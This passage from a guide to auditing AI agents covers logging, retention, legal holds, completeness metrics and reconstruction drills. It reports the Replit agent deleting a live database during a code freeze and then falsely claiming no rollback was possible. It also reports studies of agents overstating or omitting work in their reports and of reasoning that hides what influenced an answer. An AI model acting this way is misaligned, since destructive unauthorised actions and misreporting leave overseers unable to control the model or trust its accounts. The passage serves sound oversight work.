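For most agents, it is best to keep a sealed log of actions without the text and store the text separately in encrypted form. If each run's text has its own encryption key, the company can delete the key to make that text unreadable, even in backups, without breaking the log's seal. The company then has to protect and back up the keys as carefully as the text. According to Anthropic's documentation, for example, if a customer's own encryption key becomes unusable, requests for local transcripts return an error and only the session's metadata remains visible.

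Logs can contain personal data even when settings exclude text. Anthropic warns that Cowork's event stream always includes users' email addresses, the paths of connected folders and API error messages, which sometimes repeat part of a request. Some older versions of the desktop app also send text unless an administrator has turned this off. A company using Cowork can filter these fields in the collector, the program that receives the events, before storing the events.

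### Who may read and delete the records

Engineers who keep an agent running can do most of their work from times, errors and tool names. An investigator needs the logged text, but only for the runs under investigation. A sensible rule is to require a case number and a second person's approval to open the text, and to have the system log every read. In an emergency, one person may have to open it alone, and someone else can review the access the next day.

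Suppliers' access keys can support this division. Anthropic's Admin API key gives access only to the Activity Feed, so a monitoring team can use it without being able to open conversations. A Compliance Access Key can carry separate permissions to read content and to delete it. Deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, so the program that exports the logs every night shouldn't have a key with delete permission. The Activity Feed also records each call to the Compliance API, so the company can see which key someone used to read or delete data.

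### How long to keep the records

Storage costs are rarely a good reason to delete early. Suppose a company runs its agents 10,000 times a day, with 40 steps per run and 8 KB per step:

10,000 × 40 × 8 KB = 3.2 GB a day

3.2 GB × 183 days ≈ 586 GB

The 183 days match the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems. Cloud storage commonly costs two to three US cents per gigabyte per month, so storing 586 GB costs about $12 to $18 a month. Backups and search indexes add to this, and log-search products often charge far more per gigabyte than plain storage.

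This calculation holds only if the harness stores each piece of text once. If every step is a model call that adds 8 KB to the context, and the harness logs the whole context each time, a 40-step run takes up 8 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 6.56 MB. That is about twenty times the 320 KB needed to store each piece once. The daily total rises to 65.6 GB, and 183 days of logs take up about 12 TB.

A company can delete the text and the action records on different dates. At Shah and Kathrotia's 512 bytes per step, five years of action records would take about 374 GB, less than six months of full text would. A company might keep the text for six to twelve months and the action records for several years, unless the law requires otherwise. It should keep the text long enough for people to notice a harm and complain, which may take three months for a late parcel but more than a year for a refused loan.

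Action records contain personal data too, including employees' names and the times they worked. The company should write down why it needs each retention period and check that its systems delete the records when the period ends. Copies in test environments and engineers' downloads often remain after the original is deleted.

### Legal holds

When a company reasonably expects a lawsuit or an official investigation, it usually has to stop deleting records that may be relevant, which is called a legal hold. Scheduled deletion will still remove those records unless someone can suspend it for particular runs, people or dates. Suspending all deletion is simpler, but then the company keeps everyone else's data without a good reason. It is better to copy the relevant runs, with their keys and seals, into separate storage.

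The hold also has to cover suppliers, and the notice has to reach them quickly. OpenAI keeps its logs for 30 days, so a notice sent in the fifth week is too late. Anthropic's default is six years, but it doesn't cover everything. If a user deletes a chat, the Compliance API can return only the fact that it existed. If an administrator shortens the retention period for conversations, older local transcripts become unavailable immediately, and lengthening the period again doesn't restore those that have expired. Anthropic advises customers who need such material to export it as it arrives and to store each record with its source, the query, the time of the export and a hash. These details help show later that the copy is the one the supplier provided.

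Detailed logs can also increase what a company has to hand over in a lawsuit. Office 365 for IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's point that if a record shows Copilot accessed certain files for a user, the other side may demand those files, even if Copilot only opened them briefly while searching. Logging less would still be a poor choice for agents that can move money or change production systems, because the same log may be the company's best defence. Deleting old text on a fixed schedule, set before any dispute, limits the exposure and is much easier to defend than gaps in the record.

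### Monitoring employees

Agent logs also record the activity of the people who use the agents. They show what user e-318 asked for, when e-318 was working and how quickly reviewer e-205 approved a draft. Reviewers see the statistics that reveal approvals given without proper review as a measure of their job performance.

Suppliers make it easy to compare users. The analytics dashboard for Codex includes a table that ranks them by credits, conversations or current streak. OpenAI leaves out lines of code generated, which it calls a noisy proxy for productivity that can create bad incentives. The measures it does include could create similar incentives if a manager used them to rate engineers.

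In the EU, the GDPR requires a company to have a lawful basis for this kind of monitoring and to tell employees about it. Consent is rarely a sound basis because employees can't easily refuse. National law may add further requirements. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say before a company introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The company should consult the council before it turns on logging, since a later objection could stop it.

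A written policy can limit use of the logs to security, legal duties and the investigation of specific incidents, and rule out performance reviews. Access rules should enforce that policy. For routine checks, the company can count approvals by type of action or by approval screen, without reviewers' names. If one screen has a median approval time of three seconds across forty reviewers, the company should look at the screen first. It can still identify a reviewer when an incident gives it a reason to, with the same case number and second approval required for the text.

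Employees who fear that their manager will read every clumsy prompt may switch to a personal account on their own phone. The company would then have no record of the work, and its data would be on a service it has no contract with.

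## Testing the records before an incident

A company can choose good fields, seal its logs and keep them for years, and still find when a complaint arrives that the records lack the information it needs. A software update or a new tool can create a gap in the records without causing an error. The company can find such gaps before an incident by measuring how complete its records are and by having someone try to use them.

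### Counting what the log missed

To measure what a log misses, a team needs to compare it with a separate list of what the agent did, because missing entries can't be found from the log alone. The best list comes from the systems that carried out the actions, such as the mail server, the customer database and the payment system.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested how much ordinary logging loses. Each run replayed 24 recorded agent sessions with well over 300 actions in total, while the programs that forward the logs went down for 15 to 45 seconds. In 277 usable runs, the agent's own log never contained every action. All the logs and the target system's final state together contained every action in only two runs, and on average 6.8% of the actions appeared in none of these sources.

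The target system's final state doesn't show every action, because later changes can overwrite or undo earlier ones and reading a record usually leaves no trace. A team should therefore build its list of actions from the system's log of reads and changes, not from its current contents.

If that log has gaps too, the team can estimate the missing number with capture-recapture, a method also used to count wild animals. Suppose 160 actions appear in both the agent's logs and the final state, 60 only in the logs and 80 only in the final state. The logs caught 160 of the 240 actions visible in the final state, or two thirds. If they also caught two thirds of the other actions, then the 60 are two thirds of 90, and 30 are missing from both:

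60 × 80 / 160 = 30

Theodoro calculated a 95% range around each estimate, which contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Another 23 runs broke the test's technical rules, and if all 23 count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, too few to show that the method meets its 90% target. Without the final state, the range contained the true number in only 10 runs, because the remaining logs lost entries in the same outages.

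The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The estimated range then contained the true value only 19% of the time, but it looked almost as precise as before. One author tested the method on one live set-up, so a company should treat such an estimate as a rough check.

### Six metrics for one month

Nian and colleagues turn their five conditions for auditability into metrics. They define them for a single run, but a team can pool a month of runs. Suppose a customer-service agent looks up customers, sends emails and pays refunds. The team compares the harness's log for one month with the systems that carried out the work:

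| Source of the true list | Actions | Found in the harness's log | Needed fields in each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database, lookups | 5,200 | 5,070 | 3 of 4; no copy of the records returned |
| Mail server, emails | 4,100 | 4,084 | 4 of 4 |
| Payment system, refunds | 200 | 196 | 4 of 4 |
| Approval system, approvals | 500 | 450 | 2 of 4; no approver and no copy of the screen |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,800 | |

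A phase of a run is an unbroken stretch of one kind of activity, such as retrying a call or waiting for approval. The team checks the phases of 50 runs against the gateway's log, because the target systems don't show retries or blocked attempts.

| Metric | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | Share of relevant actions that appear in the log | 9,800 / 10,000 | 98.0% |
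| Record fidelity | Average share of the needed fields, over the actions that appear | (5,070 × 0.75 + 4,084 + 196 + 450 × 0.5) / 9,800 | 84.8% |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of phases that the log shows | 352 / 400 | 88.0% |
| Policy decidability | Share of mechanical rules that the log's fields can decide | 17 / 20 | 85.0% |
| Attribution completeness | Share of relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility | 8,700 / 10,000 | 87.0% |
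| Integrity level | 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for a hash chain, 3 for signatures | Hash chain | 2 |

All three undecidable rules depend on the approver's name. Attribution fails for 1,300 actions: 200 are missing from the log, 450 are approvals with no approver recorded, and 650 are a second agent's lookups with no employee identified.

The most serious gaps don't show up in the averages. Overall coverage is 98%, but one approval in ten is missing, and so are four refunds. The team should calculate each metric by type of action and publish the counts, particularly since an agent with no relevant actions scores 100% for coverage by convention. Lifecycle coverage should be reported with the amount of activity in the missing phases, which Nian and colleagues call gap burden, because a log that misses one phase in ten may have lost a single step or a thousand.

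The integrity level is the weakest of the six metrics, because a harness that signs its own false records would reach level 3.

Under the paper's definition, a run is auditable if every metric reaches a threshold that the company sets, but the paper gives no guidance on choosing the thresholds. It is reasonable to require 100% coverage for payments, approvals and messages to outsiders, and to investigate every miss. A company might tolerate a few lookups missing from the records if the database's own log includes them.

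### A reconstruction drill

The metrics show which fields exist, but not whether a person can find and combine them in time. A drill tests this with one past action:

1. Draw an action at random from the target system's list. If the team picks one itself, it will tend to pick a run it remembers.
2. Give the records to someone who had no part in the run and may not ask the people who did. That person needs the same permissions and the same approval to open personal data as in a real case.
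3. Ask for a written answer on what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible and whether the records are intact.
4. Record the time taken, including the wait for access and for suppliers.
5. List everything that the investigator could not establish, and name someone to fix each gap.

Suppose the draw selects an email from five weeks ago. The investigator finds the message, the run and the employee within 40 minutes, then spends two hours looking for the approver and gives up. The investigator also can't tell whether an address in the email came from the customer lookup, because the log has no copy of the records the lookup returned. Fixing the log won't recover these facts for the old email, so the team should make the fix and then repeat the drill with an action logged afterward.

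The age of the action matters because a drill on last week's email wouldn't reveal that a supplier deletes its logs after 30 days. The time taken also matters. If a reconstruction takes three days, a company could reach the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline before it understands the breach.

A few successful drills prove little. After ten random draws without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, and after thirty it could still be just under 10%. In the month above, only one draw in fifty would pick a refund, so the team should draw separately from the most harmful types of action.

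### Planting faults

Some drills should include faults that the investigator doesn't know about, to test whether anyone would notice damaged records. The team should plant these faults in copies or test runs, never in the live log, because planting them there would amount to tampering with evidence.

| Planted fault | How to plant it | What should reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted entry, middle of the log | Remove it from a copy | Recomputing the hash chain |
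| Deleted entries, end of the log | Remove them from a copy | The entry count in a checkpoint stored elsewhere |
| Dropped tool call | Have a test harness make the call without logging it | Comparison with the gateway or target system |
| Approval never given | Let a test action through without one | The policy check on the record, confirmed by the approval system |
| Approval given but not logged | Have a test harness skip the entry | Comparison with the approval system |

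The last two faults look identical in the harness's log, so an investigator who checks only that log could accuse an employee of skipping an approval that a colleague had given.

The exercise should include undamaged records too, because Dai and colleagues found that readers also raise false alarms. The team should count both the false alarms and the faults that the investigator missed.

### Presence is not sufficiency

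*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests what an internal auditor can miss by relying on shortcuts such as checking only that an agent has traces. Its 64 synthetic cases combine eight kinds of evidence, such as signed delegation chains and tool-firewall logs, with eight conditions. In one condition, the record is complete. In each of the other seven, it lacks the delegation, the policy, the model and prompt versions or some of the links between entries, contains conflicting identities, or consists only of the final action or only of documents written afterwards. These seven conditions also make a useful list of further faults to plant.

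| Test for calling the evidence sufficient | Cases called sufficient | Of these, wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 of 64 | 48 |
| The data fit a schema | 56 of 64 | 48 |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 of 64 | 32 |
| Four standard kinds of document all exist | 8 of 64 | 0 |
| The format's own validator accepts the record | 8 of 64 | 0 |
| A scorer finds every needed property | 8 of 64 | 0 |

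The first three tests failed in every case with a missing delegation, a missing policy or conflicting identities, but the way the benchmark was built limits what this proves. Solozobov made 56 of the 64 cases insufficient, so a test that always returned "sufficient" would be wrong 87.5% of the time. The 75% error rate for traces therefore doesn't estimate how often companies' traces are insufficient. The checklist's perfect score is also artificial, since a real company can hold all four documents and still lack an approval.

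The property scorer, based on the author's own method, avoided false assurance by scoring cautiously. It classified only 56% of 512 individual properties correctly, and only 25% of the properties concerning which action the agent requested, carried out or exceeded, so it isn't ready to replace an investigator.

A team's starting point also depends on its tools. In a smaller pilot, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) applied one schema to example traces in six vendors' formats. The agent's action was recoverable from all six, the authorisation from five and the policy from three. Overall completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%. Each format had only one handmade example, so these figures are a poor basis for choosing a vendor, but the differences give a team good reason to test the records from whichever vendor it uses.

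### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose that every agent system come with an Auditability Card, a one-page disclosure that answers six questions. For the customer-service agent, it might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which relevant actions does the system record? | Lookups, emails, refunds and approvals; 98% of them last month |
| Which phases of a run does the record cover? | 88% of those checked; some retries are missing |
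| Which policies can a program check from the record? | 17 of 20 rules; none that needs the approver's name |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | Employee, agent and tool, except for some lookups by a second agent |
| What protects the record from changes? | A hash chain, with checkpoints stored by the finance department |
| What happens when logs are missing or detached? | The target systems show the actions, but nobody can recover the model's input |

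A supplier could fill in the card for its customers, who would otherwise have to extract the same facts from its documentation. But the card is the supplier's own description, and nobody has to verify it. The card would be more useful if it included the measured figures, the date of the last drill and a list of what that drill could not establish.

### Recovering responsibility without logs

The card's last question matters when someone copies an agent's text into a report or a ticket and the link to the log is lost. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the evidence into the text itself. Each agent has a secret key that shifts the model's choice of words in a pattern too faint for a reader to notice. An auditor who holds all the keys scores the text in short windows, looks for points where the dominant pattern changes, and assigns each stretch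 to an agent.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of the tokens to the right agent, compared with 74–84% for two existing watermarking schemes adapted for the task. A language model also had to identify the agent responsible for failed runs from transcripts with the agents' names removed. It identified the right agent in 21.5–24.5% of cases with the names recovered by the method and in 0–4.2% without them. It found the exact step in 4–15% of cases, little better than the 3–10% without the method.

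These results show that some evidence of who wrote what can survive when a log is missing. The log is still needed, because without it the auditor would name the wrong agent, or none, in about three quarters of the failures. Even with all names intact, the success rate was only 33–54%. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in judging which agent is to blame.

The company must also set up the keys before the run and control how the model picks its words, which suppliers' APIs generally don't allow. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the tests didn't cover deliberate forgery. For the email to Ms Berg, the method might show which agent wrote the sentence with the address, but it couldn't show who opened the customer record, whether anyone approved the email or which rule applied.

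### What a security scan measures

Nian and colleagues also looked for signs of poor auditability in public code. They cite a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, that produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that reads an AI agent's code and configuration files without running the agent. It looks for problems such as exposed passwords, excessive permissions and input that can reach a dangerous command. On its developers' benchmark, it found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised 6 false alarms. In a later scan of the AI assistant OpenClaw, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because the scanner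 had flagged permissions that the project grants its extensions on purpose.

The 617 findings are decent evidence of weak security in six projects, some of them built for research, but only indirect evidence about auditability. The scan does not assess logging, so a project with no findings might still record nothing. The findings are relevant because an intruder who can run commands through a tool may also be able to alter the records. The scan is worth running before a release, alongside the drills.

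### What companies report about themselves

Surveys cover more organisations in less detail, and most of their sponsors sell products meant to fix the problems they report. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026), a September blog post by the research firm's content marketing director, reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls to contain agents and 35% can't shut down a rogue one. The post gives no sample size and promotes an IDC product. Neither figure concerns audit trails, despite the post's title. The post also claims that most organisations can't verify what their agents do, but it doesn't name the survey behind that claim.

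In Deloitte's 2026 survey on AI in companies, about 80% of organisations lacked mature governance for AI agents. Deloitte, which sells consulting on such governance, includes audit trails, monitoring and limits on what agents may decide in this category, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations lacked audit trails specifically.

Security vendors paid for the other surveys. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) describes one by Akto of "hundreds" of security leaders, 21% of whom reported complete visibility of their agents' behaviour, permissions, tool use or data access. The Paypers covers a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, commissioned by Token Security, which found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), commissioned by AvePoint, found that 21.1% of organisations couldn't account for unsanctioned agent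 activity. *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* (Sivesind, 2026) gives the sample as 750 enterprise leaders.

The 82% and the 21.1% are hard to reconcile, though the surveys asked different questions of different people. Part of the gap may exist because leaders can believe they account for every agent until someone discovers one they didn't know about.

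## Why a model's explanation of its failure is not an incident report

When a customer complains about an agent's email, an employee can get an explanation fastest by asking the agent "Why did you do that?" in the same conversation. The agent replies within seconds, fluently and often with an apology, and its reply resembles the written answer required in a reconstruction drill. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wrote a confession of this kind. A company in a hurry may be tempted to paste such a reply into the incident report and close the ticket.

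A model's explanation of why it did something is sometimes right and often useful. But the model generates it afterward from incomplete information, so an investigator should treat each statement in it as a lead to check.

### What happens when someone asks

Suppose the employee opens the email agent's conversation the next morning and asks, "Why did you send Ms Berg another customer's address?" The model keeps no log, so it generates a new text as its answer, from whatever the harness saved of the conversation followed by the question. It generated the email in the same way, from a different input.

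The new input may lack information the model had the day before. Compaction may have dropped the lookup result with the two customers, and the reasoning text that came before the action may be missing. If the provider has since updated the model, the explanation comes from a different model than the one that produced the output. Asking twice can also produce different reasons.

Other facts were never in the conversation. The model can't see what the approver's screen showed or what the mail server delivered unless the harness supplies those records, and nothing in the process stops it from filling the gap with a plausible story. "ChatGPT will apologize for anything", a post on the blog AI Weirdness, describes asking ChatGPT to revisit a conversation that never took place, in which the chatbot had supposedly urged a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive.

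### Three kinds of claim in the Replit confession

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day he found his live database empty. The agent's first explanation was vague: "something happened between then and now that cleared the data" (quoted in Hackaday, 2025).

According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025), Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. The agent's reply was a confession that it had run commands without permission, "panicked instead of thinking", and wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Given a 100-point scale, it scored the severity of the damage at 95.

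The agent also wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database, making a rollback of the project to an earlier saved state impossible. But Lemkin reported in a post on 19 July, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that the rollback had worked.

The agent's account mixed three kinds of claim, and each needs a different check:

| Claim | Example from Replit | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
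| What the agent did | It ran a command that emptied the live database | The database's log and the harness's record of the command |
| What state the system is in | No rollback is possible | An attempt to restore a copy |
| Why the model chose the action | It "panicked" | No log; at best, repeated runs under changed conditions |

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post that Fortune (2025) quotes. The claim about the rollback, however, was false. It also mattered most in practice, because a customer who believed it might have started to rebuild the data by hand. Checking it required no insight into the model. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation, which says that a rollback includes "any database changes", but the passage concerns the development environment, so a reader could have doubted whether it covered live data. Trying the rollback showed that it worked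 on live data too.

The false claim kept circulating after the rollback succeeded. Four days after Lemkin's post, Hackaday reported as fact that Replit had no rollback features. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the AI's "own logs confirmed the irreversible deletion", apparently meaning its chat messages. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, refers to "permanent data loss".

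Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account and would then have found out that it was wrong. He may be right, but a challenge only produces another account from the agent, and the agent could just as well have repeated the error.

No record could confirm that the agent "panicked". Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce apologies because they echo what people say, and a person in that position might well write "I panicked". Replit didn't need to know whether this was true to make its fixes, which Fortune lists as automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode that keeps the agent away from live code. Dhaka Stream reports that Masad also promised a postmortem to determine what had happened, so the company evidently didn't think the agent's confession had answered that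 question.

### How an accusing question shapes the answer

Lemkin's question already included most of what the model then confessed. In *Do not yell at the language model*, a blog post on the case, Goedecke argues that pressing a model to admit fault is a mistake. Earlier text in a conversation strongly influences what the model generates next, so a transcript full of blunders and grovelling makes further blunders more likely. Goedecke recommends a brief, matter-of-fact correction, or going back to the point just before the error. Goedecke bases this argument on how models work, without experimental evidence.

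There is some experimental evidence that models agree with false premises, and that some do so far more often than others. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests of 14 combinations of model and harness in which a user insisted on a claim that the code repository's documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted the claim without pointing out the contradiction in all six of their replies, while Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 did this in none of theirs.

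Confessions vary in the same way. *Did you lie?* (2026) covers questions about four traits, such as inventing citations, that nobody had trained into the models. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, confessed to each trait in 7 or 8 of 40 answers, while two newer Qwen models did so at most once in 40. (Llama may well invent citations without special training, so some of these confessions may be less false than the label suggests.)

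An employee questioning the model can at least avoid suggesting the answer. "List each step between 10:02 and 10:03 and the tool result it relied on" is a better prompt than "Why did you leak her address?" The employee can also ask, in a separate copy of the conversation, why the agent did something it didn't do. If the model gives an equally fluent reason for the invented action, its reason for the real one deserves little weight.

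### How reliable are agents' reports of their own work?

Agents also describe their work when no one has accused them of anything, usually in a summary at the end of a task. Researchers can compare these summaries with the logs, so there is decent evidence on how accurately agents report what they did.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examined 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the record that preceded it, and another verified the result. In 162 reports (37%), the record contradicted or didn't support at least one claim. The study also covered 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69% of which had overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the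 tables would now exist. The agent had made the edit, but the routine discarded every database command because each block began with a comment.

A withdrawal isn't proof of an error. The team started with 395 withdrawn claims and had to leave 56 of them, about one in seven, unresolved because the records didn't establish the state of the work at the time. Even a careful reader with the transcript couldn't tell exactly what had been wrong with those claims.

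Other studies found higher and lower rates, mostly because they count different things. In one part of *AgentSWE* (2026), 13 of 33 agents that ran on test cases made a claim about their work that the logs, the system's state or the output files contradicted. In the *Low-Cost Assays* tests, most configurations did not once in 12 runs take a shortcut and then report the job as done. Those tests used small repositories and one-line tasks and looked for one falsehood, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim in a report on real work. Outright false claims that a job is done may well be rare and small overstatements common.

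Omissions are probably a bigger problem for an investigator than false statements. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 developer sessions with 355,942 tool calls and found that an agent's report referred to about one action in eleven. A reader with only the report could recover roughly a fifth of the action log. The further the agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) likewise finds that omission accounts for the largest part of the gap between report and record for every agent tested. A summary has to leave things out, but if an employee asks an agent which files it changed and restores only those it lists, any files it omitted stay changed.

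Software can do much of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the record. On 419 reports it reached a macro-F1 of 93%, a score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector needs a complete record, and even that may not be enough to check a claim such as "no rollback is possible".

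### Sarkar's argument and its limits

Claims about why a model chose an action are the hardest to check. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that a model's own explanation deserves no special trust. When someone asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again to generate the explanation. To show how the first output came about, the explanation would have to draw on facts about that process, such as the internal values that led to the output. If those facts are not available during the second run, the explanation is an output like any other. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the thing they explain.

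Sarkar also describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the cases were real and could be found in legal databases. Replit's rollback claim is the same error. Whether or not models have self-knowledge, their claims about a database have to be checked against the database itself.

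The argument is sound for most explanations that companies actually collect, but its conclusion is too strong. It depends on the word "if", because some of the relevant facts can be available. In the usual design of a language model, the internal values at each position depend only on the model's weights and the text up to that point:

hₜ = f(x₁, …, xₜ; θ)

The tokens so far are x₁ to xₜ, θ is the model's weights, and hₜ is the set of internal values at position t. Later text doesn't change hₜ. If the harness sends the same text to the same weights with a question added at the end, the model recomputes the values that led to the email, apart from rounding differences, and can use them when it generates the explanation. If the transcript is condensed, reasoning text is missing or the model version has changed, then x or θ is different and the model computes different values.

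Even in the ideal case, there may be little to find. The model's internal values give each possible next token a probability. If they gave 60% to sending the email and 40% to asking the employee which Ms Berg they meant, a random draw decided between them, and there is no further reason for the choice.

Experiments at Anthropic suggest that models sometimes do use these earlier values. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply and then asked about it. The model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the internal pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model described the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the answer must have depended on internal values.

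In another of these experiments, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named an injected concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may embellish the rest of such an answer. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may do better, but a 20% success rate in a laboratory is too low to justify treating a model's explanation as an incident report.

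### Do self-explanations predict what a model will do?

If an explanation captures a model's real reasons, it should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Another model then had to guess the first one's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The team measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

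gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Every model's explanations helped on average, which is good evidence against dismissing them altogether.

But explanations from another model helped nearly as much. The team replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other four families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. Self-explanations therefore seem to contain some information about the model that other models lack, but around nine tenths of the benefit came from reasoning another model could supply. An investigator can therefore ask a second model to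 explain the same transcript, and should take particular care where the two explanations differ.

Some explanations also misled every reader, about 15% for the smallest model listed and 6–9% for the leading commercial models. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, giving the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the team swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. All the tests asked for a choice between two options, and most used tabular data, so they provide little evidence about an agent's decisions over a long run.

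Mayne had published a less encouraging result in 2025. Seven models made predictions of the same general type, and each then had to name a change to the input that would have reversed its prediction. Without further instructions, the models named changes that would almost always have reversed the prediction but were so large that they told the reader little. When asked for the smallest such change, they usually named one too small to reverse the prediction. A model's statement that it "would have asked first if the search had returned two customers" is a claim of this type.

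A model's predictions about its future conduct are no more reliable than its explanations of past failures. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that when models had only a description of a situation, their direct answers about how they would behave had almost no correlation (0.04) with what they did. They also understated their harmful behaviour. A new rule at the gateway is therefore a much better safeguard than an agent's promise that a failure won't happen again, which offers very little assurance.

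Self-reports can also change when nothing relevant has changed. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 with every tool call. One tool did nothing for the task, but its description said it would restore the system to a neutral state. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, though every run still failed. The models were rating a supposed internal state rather than explaining an action, but the results show how easily the wording of a tool description can affect a self-report.

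To test an agent's stated reason properly, a team has to change the supposed cause and run the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim of the form "the agent did this because of that" needs such evidence. Suppose the email agent explains that it included an address in its draft because the courier's message contained a request to confirm the delivery address. The team restores the run to the point before the draft, with the email tool disconnected, and generates 20 drafts with the request and 20 without it. If 14 of the first group include an address and only 2 of the second do, the results support the explanation. If both groups include it equally often, the explanation is probably wrong.

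The restored state has to match the original, and identical fingerprints don't guarantee that it does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored snapshots with identical fingerprints, but the continuation differed from the live run in 9 of 24 cases at one rate of tool failures and in 20 of 24 at a higher rate. The snapshot had left out the position of a random number generator. When they restored that as well, all 24 cases matched. A human investigator who only reads a transcript also can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened alongside the failure.

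### Reasoning written before the action

The reasoning text that many models generate before a tool call deserves more weight than a later explanation. No accusation has influenced it, and it is part of the model's input for the tool call, so it may have affected that call. If the model writes in this text that two customers are named Berg and then picks one without checking, the investigator has a strong lead.

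A model's written reasoning can still omit what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two earlier studies that showed this. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that a biased prompt, such as one in which a supposed expert suggested an answer, could change a model's answer without the written reasoning mentioning the bias. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

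Young repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 74.8%, but this isn't evidence that the model had become more honest since 2025, because Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge applied a broader definition. Classifying the same cases a second way gave 82.6% overall, so the percentages depend heavily on the method.

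For a company, two details in these results matter more than the averages. Models were least likely to acknowledge a claim about their own earlier answer ("you selected B in a previous conversation"), doing so 35.5% of the time. Agents that keep notes between runs see text like this all the time. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning texts contained an acknowledgment, but only 28.6% of final answers did. Young reads this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the question asked only for an option, and a short answer leaves out how the model arrived at it. Either way, a harness that saves only the final answers loses the more informative text.

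Evidence from multiple-choice questions may not apply to agents. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to oversee the most advanced models.

A company that can't obtain the model's reasoning could have the agent output a short reason with every tool call and have the harness log it. This takes little effort, and the reason is at least written before the action. But asking for reasons may change the agent's decisions, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so the team should test the agent again after adding the reason field.

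### Training models to confess

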